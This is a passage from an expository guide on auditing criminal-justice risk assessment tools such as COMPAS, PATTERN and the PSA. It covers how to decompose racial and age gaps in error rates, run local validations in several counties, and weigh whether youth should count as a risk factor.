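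The paper's example is a model of new arrests for violence in Broward County, where 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had such an arrest. With a threshold of 25 percent, Black defendants had a much higher FPR. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer ranking of Black defendants didn't cause the gap. A lower FPR doesn't prove that a tool has improved, as the researchers showed by deliberately making the scores of Black defendants less accurate. They gave a mix of low-risk and high-risk people the group's average score. This lowered the FPR for Black defendants, but it matched the white rate only once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

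To test for this cause, an auditor can weight people so that both groups have the same distribution of scores. In the example, each person in group C scored at 60 percent gets a weight of 2, and each person scored at 10 percent gets a weight of 0.6. This raises group C's FPR to 25 percent and closes the gap. If a gap remained, outcome rates would have to differ between the groups at some scores.

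The best possible predictions for each group would pass this test, but they usually wouldn't have equal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues consider six ways in which groups can differ. Only one guarantees equal false positive and false negative rates, and only if the model ignores group membership. In that one, the groups differ only in how common the outcome is. People with the outcome have the same mix of recorded facts in every group, and so do people without it.

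Passing the test shows only that a tool is calibrated within groups. Crude tools and tools fitted to distorted arrest records can also be calibrated this way, so a tool that passes may still be flawed.

### Too few cases from one group

Because fitting counts every case equally, a model can learn a pattern that holds only for the majority. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows mathematically that an imbalance between groups can widen the gap in their errors when the imbalance strengthens a misleading pattern.

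*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with photographs of birds. If water birds nearly always appear in front of water, a model may learn to recognize the water instead of the bird. Suppose the background is misleading in 5 percent of photographs and the model follows the background 98 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, those 5 percent account for about 72 percent of the model's errors. Adding more photographs with misleading backgrounds to the training data could stop the model from relying on the background, but adding photographs in the same proportions as before would not.

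A learning curve shows whether more cases would help. The auditor fits the model on 1,000 cases, then on 2,000, 5,000 and so on, and each time measures the error for each group on cases held back for testing. Chen and colleagues found that such curves usually follow

error = αn^−β + δ

where *n* is the number of cases. The first term shrinks as *n* grows. The floor δ consists of noise and any bias that more cases can't remove.

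They tried this on US census data by predicting which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40 percent. With the full data, the model missed 39 percent of the high-earning men and 45 percent of the high-earning women. From the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points. The gap in false positive rates was already at its estimated floor of 8 points, so more cases would probably not narrow it. Such floors are hard to estimate because, at the sample sizes most agencies have, the part of the gap that shrinks with more data outweighs the part that remains.

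Another check for variance is the bootstrap. The auditor draws many random resamples of the training records, fits a model to each, and looks at whether the models agree about the same person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this as the chance that two of the models agree:

agreement = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here *B* is the number of models, B₁ is how many flag the person and B₀ is how many don't. If 82 of 101 models flag someone, the agreement is 0.69. An even split gives about 0.5.

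Across 101 models fitted to the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had agreement below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether the tool flagged them depended mostly on which records the developers happened to use. This instability is a serious problem for those people, but it doesn't explain the racial gap in error rates, because agreement was almost identical across racial groups. In the census income data, by contrast, predictions were less stable for men than for women.

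A group's size alone is a poor guide to its error rate. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients, of whom 71 percent were white and 3 percent Hispanic. Their model had its lowest error for Hispanic patients.

In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), a model trained only on white offenders sorted people into much the same risk classes as a model trained on everyone. The paper suggests that the processes leading to recidivism may be very similar for Black and white offenders, which would explain the result. The comparison relies on recorded arrests, so it can't show whether police detect offenses equally in both groups.

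### The same fact with different meanings

In group B, a past contact meant a risk of 20 percent instead of 40. Similarly, in Broward County, the same COMPAS score meant a lower risk for women than for men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the two-point difference persisted across the scale.

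An auditor can look for such differences by refitting the model with group membership included, letting the weight on each fact vary by group, and testing both versions on cases not used for fitting. If the new version predicts better for a group, the original model gave the wrong weights to that group's facts or lacked a fact that group membership stands in for. Pfohl and colleagues ran a version of this test on US census data. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but it made much less difference to predictions of income.

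Fitting a separate model for each group is the most flexible option, but each model is then fitted to fewer cases. Chen and colleagues found in early trials that separate models raised the error rates for both groups. If a separate model for a small group brings no improvement, the facts may predict the outcome in the same way in both groups, or there may be too few cases to detect a difference.

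Prior arrests are an obvious possible cause. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) took 10,000 people from a set of criminal records and simulated the offenses they had committed without being arrested. When the researchers matched Black and white people on age, sex and total offenses, the gap in risk scores was much larger than when they matched on arrests instead of total offenses. If the simulation is realistic, a tool that counts arrests gives Black people higher scores than white people who have behaved the same way. The researchers found no such increase for Hispanic people, possibly because of limits in the data.

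Medical records have a similar problem. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the availability and completeness of family histories differed by sex, race, ethnicity and language. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from family history. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group.

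Including race can correct for a badly recorded predictor only if the outcome is recorded accurately, which may not be true of arrests.

### Missing facts and thin records

When noise is the problem, the auditor needs to know which facts to collect. To find out, Chen and colleagues suggest dividing people into clusters and looking for the clusters where error rates differ most between groups. In the census data, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but 16 percent of the men. In all other jobs, it missed 54 percent of the women and 46 percent of the men. The recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, so recording the type of management job in more detail might help. In the intensive care data, the error rate among cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. Some of these gaps may be due to chance,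 so it is worth confirming them on new cases before paying to collect more facts.

The database may already have fields for the relevant facts but contain less data in them for one group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in US credit scores, using the files of 50 million people. Nobody can observe whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so they checked whether the applicant defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan. The AUC of the scores was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

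Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a better model would close the gap. Neither fitting separate models by group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight narrowed it much, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of variables. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, accounted for about half of the gap. They estimate that making the scores equally precise could reduce the disparity in mortgage approvals by up to half. That would require better records, but people who are refused credit have less chance to build them.

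Errors in the outcome can also affect only one group. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognize dense breast tissue in X-ray images. They deliberately mislabeled 30 percent of the patients in one density category, but only for one manufacturer's machines, which supplied under 3 percent of the data. The share of dense images that the model recognized fell from 92 to 75 percent for that manufacturer and stayed at about 91 percent for the largest one. They could measure this effect because they had kept the correct labels, which an agency usually doesn't have.

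### Splitting PATTERN's gap

On PATTERN's general scale, the false positive rate is 19.0 percent for white men and 40.6 percent for Black men. The equation that links the FPR to the base rate, PPV and FNR can divide this gap of 21.6 points into parts. With the exact counts from the National Institute of Justice, the equation for white men is

0.760 × 0.396 × 0.630 = 0.190

and for Black men it is

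1.001 × 0.524 × 0.775 = 0.406

The three factors are p/(1 − p), (1 − PPV)/PPV and 1 − FNR. Raising only the base rate of white men, from 43.2 percent to the 50.0 percent of Black men, increases their FPR by 6.0 points to 25.0 percent. Then lowering the FNR from 37.0 to 22.5 percent adds 5.7 points, and lowering the PPV from 71.6 to 65.6 percent adds the remaining 9.9.

How much of the difference in error rates is attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors are changed. The factors multiply, so a change made later acts on a larger number and seems to matter more.

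| Points added to the FPR | If changed first | If changed last | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher base rate | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Lower FNR | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Lower PPV | 6.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

The difference in base rates accounts for less than half of the gap, whatever order the steps of the calculation are taken in. The three steps are not separate causes. If a tool overpredicts for a group, for example, it flags more people whose real risk is below the intended threshold. This lowers the PPV, and it also lowers the FNR because some of the extra people flagged reoffend.

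The counts show overprediction at every risk level:

| Share who recidivated within three years | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk | 12% | 7% |
| Low risk | 32% | 30% |
| Medium risk | 63% | 55% |
| High risk | 80% | 76% |

If white men were spread across the four risk levels as Black men are, their FPR would be 36.8 percent. On that comparison, 17.8 of the 21.6 percentage points come from the larger share of Black men at medium and high risk, and 3.8 from different outcomes within the levels. The 17.8 percentage points aren't necessarily justified, because PATTERN's own scoring puts men in those levels. Criminal history alone can add 40 points to a man's score, which is enough for medium risk, and being young can add 35. Only 12 percent of Black men were in the lowest category of criminal history, compared with 33 percent of white men. If those histories partly reflect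 heavier policing, the risk levels partly reflect it too.

A shortage of cases is unlikely to explain the different error rates, since Black men were the largest group in the study. Noisier records could explain why the AUC is 0.75 for Black men and 0.80 for white men, but the review found no clear sign that an extra point on the scale predicts less for Black men. Their scores are also closer together, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points against 24.5, which by itself lowers the AUC.

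The pattern is consistent with a tool that gives Black men too high a baseline score. This could happen because a fact such as criminal history predicts risk differently for them, or because the tool lacks information that would distinguish them from others. The published counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Someone with the individual records could begin by refitting the model with a separate weight on criminal history for each racial group and checking how much of the overprediction disappears.

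## Testing the tool in the place where it will be used

The Bureau of Prisons runs one national system, but the PSA serves hundreds of separate courts. Its developers used about 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions, so one county's practices are less likely to dominate the weights. However, the weights reflect an average, and any particular county may be far from it. A local validation tests the tool on records from the place where officials use it or plan to.

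### How local practice gets into a score

*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a validation for Multnomah County, Oregon, lists the points for the PSA's missed-court scale. Up to 5 of the 7 points come from earlier missed hearings. People can collect those points without trying to avoid court if they live hours from the courthouse or their county schedules many short hearings. Unreliable people can avoid the points where clerks don't log every absence. On the new-arrest scale, a pending charge adds 3 of the 13 points, so scores also depend on how quickly prosecutors file charges and drop weak ones. Heavier policing raises both the prior record and the chance of a new arrest.

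Local practice also affects the outcome. Text message reminders, for example, could reduce missed hearings for everyone, though none of the validations below measured the effect of reminders or of distance to court. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) provides better evidence about hearing schedules. In March 2022, New Mexico's Supreme Court ordered regular status hearings for defendants out of custody. The records contain 21 such hearings for 2017–2021 and 2,492 for 2022–2023. The share of cases with a missed date rose from 19.7 percent before the pandemic to 29.7 percent for cases opened between March 2020 and May 2023. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings were probably the main cause. Defendants may have been as reliable as before but had more dates to miss.

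### A shift in level or a change in meaning

Suppose a tool gives three defendants a 10, 20 and 40 percent chance of missing court, and these figures are right in the county where its developers fitted it. A second county sends reminders that halve everyone's odds. The true chances there are about 5, 11 and 25 percent. The tool overstates the risk for all three people but still ranks them correctly. An analyst can repair this by recalibration, which changes the probability attached to each score and leaves the scoring alone:

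log-odds in the new county = *a* + log-odds from the tool

Here the local cases would give *a* = −0.69, the logarithm of one half. The PSA gives courts a score, not a probability, so recalibrating it would mean publishing the local outcome rate for each score and revising the local table of release conditions.

Recalibration fails when the predictors mean something different in the new place. Suppose that where the tool was fitted, people with an old missed hearing miss court 40 percent of the time and people with a pending charge 20 percent. In the new county, clerks record a missed hearing whenever someone arrives late, and the two rates are reversed. Adding a constant moves both estimates in the same direction, so the tool still ranks people with an old missed hearing as the higher risk. The county needs new weights or a better record of missed hearings.

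The AUC can't detect a shift in level. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports nearly equal AUCs for predicting missed court dates in two New Mexico districts, 0.704 in the First and 0.700 in the Thirteenth. Yet 65.0 percent of defendants in the First made all their court dates, compared with 78.9 percent in the Thirteenth. Scores were somewhat higher in the First, which probably explains about 4 points of the 14-point gap. Most of the rest looks like a shift in level, so a single statewide table of risks would be wrong for at least one of the districts.

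### Pennington County

Pennington County, South Dakota, adopted the PSA in 2018 as part of an effort to shrink its jail population. Native American people make up about 10 percent of the county's residents and half of the people in its jail. For *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) received 20,326 cases from 2018 to 2021, of which they could use 4,570.

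The researchers dropped 8,320 cases that were still open and 2,762 that ended early through a dismissal, a decision not to prosecute or a guilty plea at the first hearing. They also excluded 2,956 defendants who had been assigned bail, because the data didn't show who had paid it and left jail, 1,568 whose bond information was missing, and 150 who were held without bail or released on probation. That left only people released on a promise to return, so the study has a severe selective labels problem.

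| AUC | Missed court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| White people | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Native American people | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.62 |

For Native American people, the missed-court scale predicted slightly worse than chance. Among those with the lowest score, 57 percent missed a court date, compared with 40 percent of those with the highest. The rate should rise with the score, as it did among white people, from 16 to 47 percent.

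Zottola and colleagues used the same kind of regression as the PATTERN review, with an added interaction term:

log-odds of missing court = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

A nonzero b₂ alone would mean that one group's odds differ by the same factor at every score, whereas a nonzero b₃ means that each extra point changes the odds by a different factor for that group. For white people, each point multiplied the odds of missing court by 1.36. For Native American people, the interaction reduced that factor to 0.94 (1.36 × 0.69), so an extra point went with slightly lower odds. Each point multiplied the odds by about 1.04 for women and 1.15 for men. The new-arrest scale showed no significant interaction by race or sex.

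Part of the reversal may come from the county's database. Staff could record only the first event in a case, either a missed court date or a new arrest, so a missed date after an arrest went unrecorded. Of the cases involving Native American people, 42 percent had a recorded missed date and 40 percent a recorded arrest, leaving few with neither. If high scorers tended to be arrested first, their recorded rate of missed court dates would be too low. But this limit could only lower the recorded rate, so it can't explain why Native American people with the lowest score missed court more than three times as often as white people with the same score.

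Another reason for caution is that the data had no release or case-closing dates, so the researchers couldn't account for how long each person had been at risk. Their summary also gives the share of people with neither a missed court date nor an arrest as about two thirds, but their counts imply 26 percent.

Zottola and colleagues recommend that the county stop using the missed-court scores to set release conditions and use them, if at all, to offer voluntary help with getting to court. The results support no longer using the scores to set release conditions. Using them to offer help is harder to defend, because offering it to high scorers would leave out the low-scoring Native American defendants who missed court most often. Offering help to everyone would avoid this problem.

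### Other counties

Pennington's result is unusual. Of the 12 earlier PSA validations that Zottola and colleagues list, none rated the missed-court scale below "fair" overall. Four recent sets of results show how much the meaning of a score varies:

| | Missed court: score 1 | Score 6 | AUC | New arrest: score 1 | Score 6 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington County, SD | 33% | 41% | 0.55 | 14% | 50% | 0.63 |
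| Bernalillo County, NM | 11% | 45% | 0.66 | 8% | 30% | 0.64 |
| First and Thirteenth Districts, NM | 10% | 52% | 0.71 | 8% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Multnomah County, OR | 15% | 43% | 0.63 | 8% | 32% | 0.66 |

A judge in Bernalillo County who relied on the PSA's development data would put the risk at the top new-arrest score at 55 percent, nearly twice the real risk. Some of the variation comes from differences in how places define outcomes and use the tool. For example, Multnomah County counts a missed hearing only if it led to a bench warrant, and New Mexico uses the PSA only for felonies.

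The verbal ratings also vary, so it is better to compare the numbers. An AUC of 0.60 would be "fair" by the benchmarks in the Pennington report, "weak" by those in Multnomah's and "poor" by those in the New Mexico statewide study.

Racial gaps are not always in the same direction. Zottola and colleagues list eight validations that tested whether scores relate to outcomes differently by race. Five found a difference on the missed-court scale, three on the new-arrest scale and none on the violence scale. APPR's *PSA Research*, a set of summaries from the project that supports the tool's users, gives some of the details. In Kentucky, Black people got lower missed-court scores than white people who missed court equally often. In Lucas County, Ohio, Black people missed court more often than white people at low scores and less often at the highest. In Kane County, Illinois, some accuracy measures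 favored Black people and others favored white people.

In Bernalillo County, the missed-court scale had nearly the same AUC for Native American defendants (0.662, with 1,782 cases) as for white defendants (0.659), so the Pennington reversal does not hold for Native American defendants everywhere either.

Secondhand summaries of these studies can conflict. For Pierce County, Washington, Zottola and colleagues list a significant difference by race in how well the missed-court scale ranks people, but APPR reports no significant differences. A county that wants to rely on someone else's validation should read the original tables.

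Whether a gap gets reported can also depend on the significance threshold. *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, by DeMichele, Silver and colleagues, covers 26,336 white, Black and Hispanic men and women in three counties. Its figures match those for Fulton County, Georgia, and Pierce and Thurston counties in Washington, so the study reexamines earlier validations instead of adding new places. Of 42 comparisons of AUCs, one showed a significant difference. In the county that matches Fulton, the missed-court scale ranked Black men less well than white women (0.603 against 0.685).

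But the researchers required a p-value below 0.001 because they had a large sample and made many comparisons. In the county that matches Pierce, the AUC for missed court dates was 0.500 for 818 white women. The scores worked differently for them than for white men, but the p-value of 0.003 was too high to count as significant. Pennington's gap between women and men, with a p-value of 0.012, did count because Zottola and colleagues used a looser threshold. A finding of "no significant difference" under the stricter threshold therefore offers little reassurance to white women in the county that matches Pierce. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, also developed the PSA, though the researchers had no part in building it.

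In Multnomah County, men and women had similar AUCs but missed court at different rates when they had the same score. Lovins and Magnuson analyzed 7,077 of 34,920 assessments. For missed court, they found AUCs of 0.639 for men and 0.619 for women, and between 0.607 and 0.635 for white, Black and Hispanic people. They concluded that the PSA works similarly across these groups. Yet their charts show that women missed court more often than men at every score. The rates were 21 percent for women and 13 percent for men at score 1, and 56 percent for women and 40 percent for men at score 6. The scale ranks women about as well as men but understates their risk relative to men's. Because this is mainly a difference in level, the county could correct for it by interpreting scores separately by sex.

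In Multnomah County, the PSA also predicted missed court dates less well for felonies (AUC 0.587) than for misdemeanors (AUC 0.631). Its violence flag had an AUC of 0.524. The county had already decided not to show judges the flag, and Lovins and Magnuson support that decision.

### An item that doesn't predict

A scale can pass validation overall and still contain an item that has almost no predictive value locally. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest score of anyone aged 22 or younger. In Bernalillo County, this item's correlation with new arrests was −0.016, practically zero. Another age item, for people aged 20 or younger charged with a violent offense, had a correlation of 0.012 with new violent arrests. An earlier validation in the county found similar results.

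A weak correlation isn't enough to reject an item. Young people have had less time to build up a criminal record, which could hide a real effect of age among people with similar records. But age was also among the least useful items in a model that included the others. Severson and Ferguson advise the courts to study the relation between age and failure more closely, then reduce the points for age, change the age limits or drop the items.

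Age may matter more elsewhere in the same state. In the First and Thirteenth Districts, Severson and colleagues found that age at arrest was the most important predictor of new arrests in both machine learning models they tried. The two studies measured importance differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test the items in each place before changing their weights statewide.

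### New Mexico's missing records

The statewide study was supposed to cover six judicial districts outside Bernalillo County. Jail records were reliable enough in only two of them, the First and the Thirteenth, which reduced the sample from 53,268 cases to 10,872. Researchers need a release date to tell whether a person was out of jail and could have missed a hearing, but release logs were missing for at least 40.5 percent of cases overall and for 50 to 60 percent in some counties. Many of the available logs were handwritten or badly scanned.

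The researchers meant the usable sample to include only people released before trial, but their table lists only 83 percent as released. If the rest were in jail, some of the recorded "appearances" don't show whether people come to court on their own.

Race was missing for 64.6 percent of the sample. The remaining records included 2,528 Hispanic, 958 white, 275 Native American and 78 Black defendants. Severson and colleagues therefore didn't test whether the PSA works equally well across racial groups. An AUC for the 275 Native American defendants would have had a margin of error of about 0.08, small enough to detect a failure as complete as Pennington's. But defendants with recorded race may differ from the rest, so a good result would have proved little.

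The researchers could test the tool separately by sex. The AUC for missed court appearances was 0.730 for women and 0.703 for men, the opposite of the pattern in Pennington. They recommend that New Mexico continue to use the PSA while improving its records, but for four of the six districts that recommendation is based on results from other places.

### Steps of a local validation

1. Score old cases before the tool goes into use. DeMichele and colleagues calculated PSA scores from 2017–2018 records in counties that hadn't yet adopted it. This works because the PSA needs only a person's age, charges and criminal history. As in the PATTERN review, the scores can't have influenced the outcomes.

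2. Choose which cases to include, and report how many people from each group every exclusion removes. Lovins and Magnuson used closed cases and each person's first assessment, so that nobody counted twice. Using only closed cases favors short ones, which give people less time to miss court or get arrested.

3. Check the outcomes against the original records. In the two New Mexico districts, researchers looked cases up by hand and agreed with the state's data on 99 percent of missed court dates and 92.7 percent of new arrests. Coverage matters as well. The Kane County study had no statewide criminal records, so an arrest elsewhere in Illinois could look like a success.

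4. Tabulate the outcome rate at each score, overall and by group, with the number of people in each cell. This is where a shift in level shows up.

5. Calculate the AUC for each group with its confidence interval, then fit the regression with the interaction term. If scores rank people poorly or the interaction is large, recalibration won't be enough.

6. Decide about each scale separately. A county can keep the new-arrest scale and drop the missed-court scale or the violence flag.

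7. Repeat the test. Severson and Ferguson cite a professional standard of every two to three years, while the guidelines that Zottola and colleagues cite recommend about every five.

A county can make its next test much easier by recording the right data now. Zottola and colleagues ask Pennington to record the date each person leaves jail, the date the case ends, every missed hearing and new arrest, and whether each arrest was for violence. New Mexico's experience suggests recording race as well.

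### When a county is too small

Los Alamos County had 74 PSA assessments in the New Mexico data, and Mora County had 106. If 18 of the 74 people in Los Alamos missed court, an AUC of 0.65 would have a confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.80, so the scale could be anywhere from useless to excellent. Even the overall missed-court rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the sample would be far too small to compare groups.

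Such a county can pool its records with those of its neighbors. Severson and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which treats each court as one member of a family of courts. In a simple version, the estimate for a small court is

w × (its own rate) + (1 − w) × (the rate across all courts), with w = n / (n + k)

where *n* is the number of cases in the court and *k* is larger the more alike the courts are. With 74 cases and a *k* of 148, *w* is one third. If 36 percent of people missed court locally and 24 percent did across all courts, the estimate is 28 percent. The same method can estimate how steeply risk rises with the score in each court.

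Pooling works well if the small county resembles the others. If it is an exception like Pennington, the model will pull its results toward the average and may hide the tool's failure there. Counties that share a court system, hearing rules and a reminder service are therefore better partners than counties that only have similar populations. A small county can also combine several years of its own cases, though rules and practices may change over those years.

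Some groups will be too small to test even in a large county. Multnomah's sample had 145 Native American people, and Lovins and Magnuson excluded them from the accuracy tests, along with Asian people and Pacific Islanders. They recommend publishing simple tables of outcomes for these groups but warn against concluding anything about how well the PSA predicts for them. Until a county can pool enough cases, it could use these groups' untested scores only to offer reminders or transport, and not to decide on detention or supervision.

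## Testing the tool across ages and birth cohorts

A county with no record of its defendants' race can still test the PSA by age, because nobody can score the PSA without knowing how old a defendant is. Arrests are most common in the late teens and early twenties and become rarer through adulthood. Most justice tools therefore add points for youth, often as many as they add for a serious criminal record. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, compared the two in tools with public scoring:

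| Tool | Points for being 18 instead of 50 | Points for a record | The record in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 2 | 2 | Three or more violent convictions |
| PCRA (federal, after conviction) | 2 | 2 | Three to six arrests |
| Virginia, drug sentencing | 8 | 5 | Three adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, fraud and larceny sentencing | 21 | 15 | Three or more adult felony convictions |

### Accurate scores, unequal errors

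Suppose a tool scores people by age and criminal record, and every score matches the observed rate of new arrests. It scores 1,000 young people and 1,000 older people, and the two groups have the same mix of records.

| Record | People in each age group | Score if young | Score if older |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 20% | 5% |
| Some | 300 | 40% | 20% |
| Long | 200 | 60% | 40% |

With a threshold of 40 percent, the tool flags 500 young people and 200 older ones.

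| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 340 | 165 |
| FPR | 39% | 14% |
| FNR | 29% | 52% |

Most of the difference comes from people with some record. The tool flags all 300 young people in this group, including 180 who are not arrested again. It flags none of the 300 older people, so it misses 60 who are arrested again. As in Hedden's coin example, the error rates differ even though every score is right.

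### How much of a COMPAS score is age

Because the COMPAS formula is secret, Stevenson and Slobogin worked backward from the scores of 4,020 Broward County defendants. They fitted a regression that predicted each person's violence score from age alone, with a separate term for every year of age, and calculated how much of the variation in scores it explained:

share explained = 1 − (variation among people of the same age) / (variation among everyone)

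After they adjusted this figure for the number of terms, age explained 57 percent, which they round to "almost 60%." Criminal history and the current charge together explained about 20 percent, and sex and race together about 10 percent. When they added age last, to a model with the other six factors, it explained another 48 percent, while no other factor added more than 5 percent. Age mattered less for the general recidivism score, where it explained 27 percent alone and 23 percent when added last.

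These percentages describe differences between defendants, so they don't mean that 57 percent of any one person's score comes from age. Some of the effect attributed to age may come from factors missing from the data, such as employment, which varies with age and is covered in the COMPAS questionnaire. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that young people get higher scores either way. That is a good answer for a defendant, but someone repairing the tool needs to know which item to change.

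In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) raise this objection about missing data and try a different method. According to the developer's documentation, each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If so, when scores are plotted against age, first-time arrestees with the lowest possible values on everything else should fall on a straight line, with everyone else above it. In the Broward data, the lower edge of the plot was a curve. This is good evidence against the documentation but not proof, because Rudin and colleagues could check only some of the questionnaire items. They also criticize Stevenson and Slobogin for using linear models, although a regression with a separate term for every year of age can follow a curve.

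Their most useful result for an auditor is that, by ProPublica's measure, a model that used only age was as unequal by race as COMPAS. Such a model can produce a higher false positive rate for Black defendants only if those who did not reoffend were more often young enough to be flagged than white defendants who did not reoffend. An auditor who finds a racial gap should therefore compare the races again within each age band. If the gap shrinks within age bands, the overall gap still burdens the same people, but removing the tool's other items probably wouldn't close it.

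### Tools that include age and still get it wrong

A tool that gives points for youth can still give too many or too few. Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how to supervise people and reduce their risk. Youth adds at most 2 of its 18 points. In *Age, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2017), which Palo Alto University has summarized, Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the PCRA on 7,350 people in three age bands: 25 or under, 26 to 40, and 41 or over. The AUC was at least 0.70 in every band, so the scores ranked people reasonably well at all ages. But within each risk category, older people had fewer new arrests than younger people. The PCRA overestimated the risk of older people and underestimated that of younger people. The researchers had expected at most the overestimate for older people.

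Underestimating risk for the young and overestimating it for the old go together. Suppose three age bands each have the same number of people with 8 points, and 45 percent of the youngest, 35 percent of the middle band and 25 percent of the oldest have a new arrest. An officer who goes by the average of 35 percent will be 10 percentage points too low for the youngest and 10 too high for the oldest. This happens when a tool gives age too little weight, or counts a long record against people who have simply had more years to build one up. Too much weight on age reverses the errors, because young people then reach 8 points with hardly any record. Overweighting age may be a risk in places like Bernalillo County, where the PSA's age item barely predicted new arrests.

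Monahan and colleagues suggest adding age categories, giving age more weight, or interpreting each score differently by age. They acknowledge that any change that lowers risk estimates for older people will raise them for younger people, who may then face harsher treatment. Better calibration could therefore widen the gap in false positive rates between the two groups.

The shortage of older cases is part of the problem. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) reports that developers usually build risk scales for sex offenders on samples whose average age is well under 50. The study used 8,390 cases from 24 samples to work out new age weights for two of these scales, Static-99 and Static-2002.

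*Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, by Silver, DeMichele and colleagues, tested the PSA on 31,527 people booked into jail in three counties in 2017 and 2018. It measured age in years, from 18 to 68, instead of grouping people into broad bands. The abstract concludes that the PSA is valid whatever a defendant's age, mainly because an extra point on the scale raised the odds of each outcome by about the same factor at every age. But among people with the same score and similar cases, each additional year of age lowered the odds of a new arrest by 1.5 percent, or 26 percent over 20 years. If a 25-year-old has a 25 percent chance of a new arrest, a comparable 45-year-old with the same score has a chance of about 20 percent. A judge who treats the two alike overestimates the older defendant's risk. The paper's discussion acknowledges a modest difference by age.

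The results also depended on the method and the county. When Silver and colleagues repeated the analysis with the three PCRA age bands, the scores did predict differently across the bands. In the smallest county, with 3,002 people, age made no detectable difference to any outcome.

### Should youth count against anyone?

Even a correct weight on age is controversial, because courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency. The US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juveniles in 2005 and mandatory life without parole for them in 2012, partly because it considered them less to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that youth can both lower blame and raise risk. They worry that a judge who reads "high risk of violence" will also take it as a judgment of character, and so blame someone for being young.

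Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants, James and Carl. James is 18, faces a marijuana charge, has another one pending and once missed a hearing. Carl is 40, is charged with aggravated assault and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could easily get the same COMPAS violence score. Stevenson and Slobogin want judges to see the three facts that contributed most to each score, so that a judge would know James's came largely from his age.

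*Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects to any sentencing tool that counts youth as an aggravating factor. It cites research finding that after Virginia adopted its tool, offenders under 23 became 4 percent more likely than older ones to be incarcerated and received sentences 13 percent longer. The increases would have been 15 and 60 percent if judges had followed every recommendation, so judges evidently reduced the tool's effect on young people but didn't eliminate it.

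The obvious remedy is to leave age out. In the invented example above, the tool would then score people with no record at 12.5 percent, some record at 30 percent and a long record at 50 percent. The original tool flagged 320 of the people who would be arrested again. To flag as many of them without using age, the agency would have to flag everyone with a long record and a random two thirds of those with some record.

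| False positives | Young | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With age | 260 | 120 | 380 |
| Without age | 200 | 280 | 480 |

Sixty fewer young people and 160 more older people are flagged needlessly. An agency could instead flag fewer people, but it would then miss more future offenses, and the harm would fall on victims. Deleting the age item also does not remove all trace of age. The LSI-R, another widely used tool, has no age item, but Stevenson and Slobogin note that several of its other items, such as employment, probably vary with age.

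The objection to counting youth as a risk factor is strongest at sentencing, where judges weigh blame and risk together. It is weaker for bail, because no court has yet convicted the defendant and the judge is supposed to consider only what might happen before trial. Even for bail, someone has to decide whether a few weeks in jail harm an 18-year-old more than a 40-year-old.

### The same age in a different year

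Another defense of using age is that everyone is young once, so a rule that burdens 20-year-olds burdens each person only for a while. This makes the rule fair between generations only if the tool is equally accurate for 20-year-olds born in different years.

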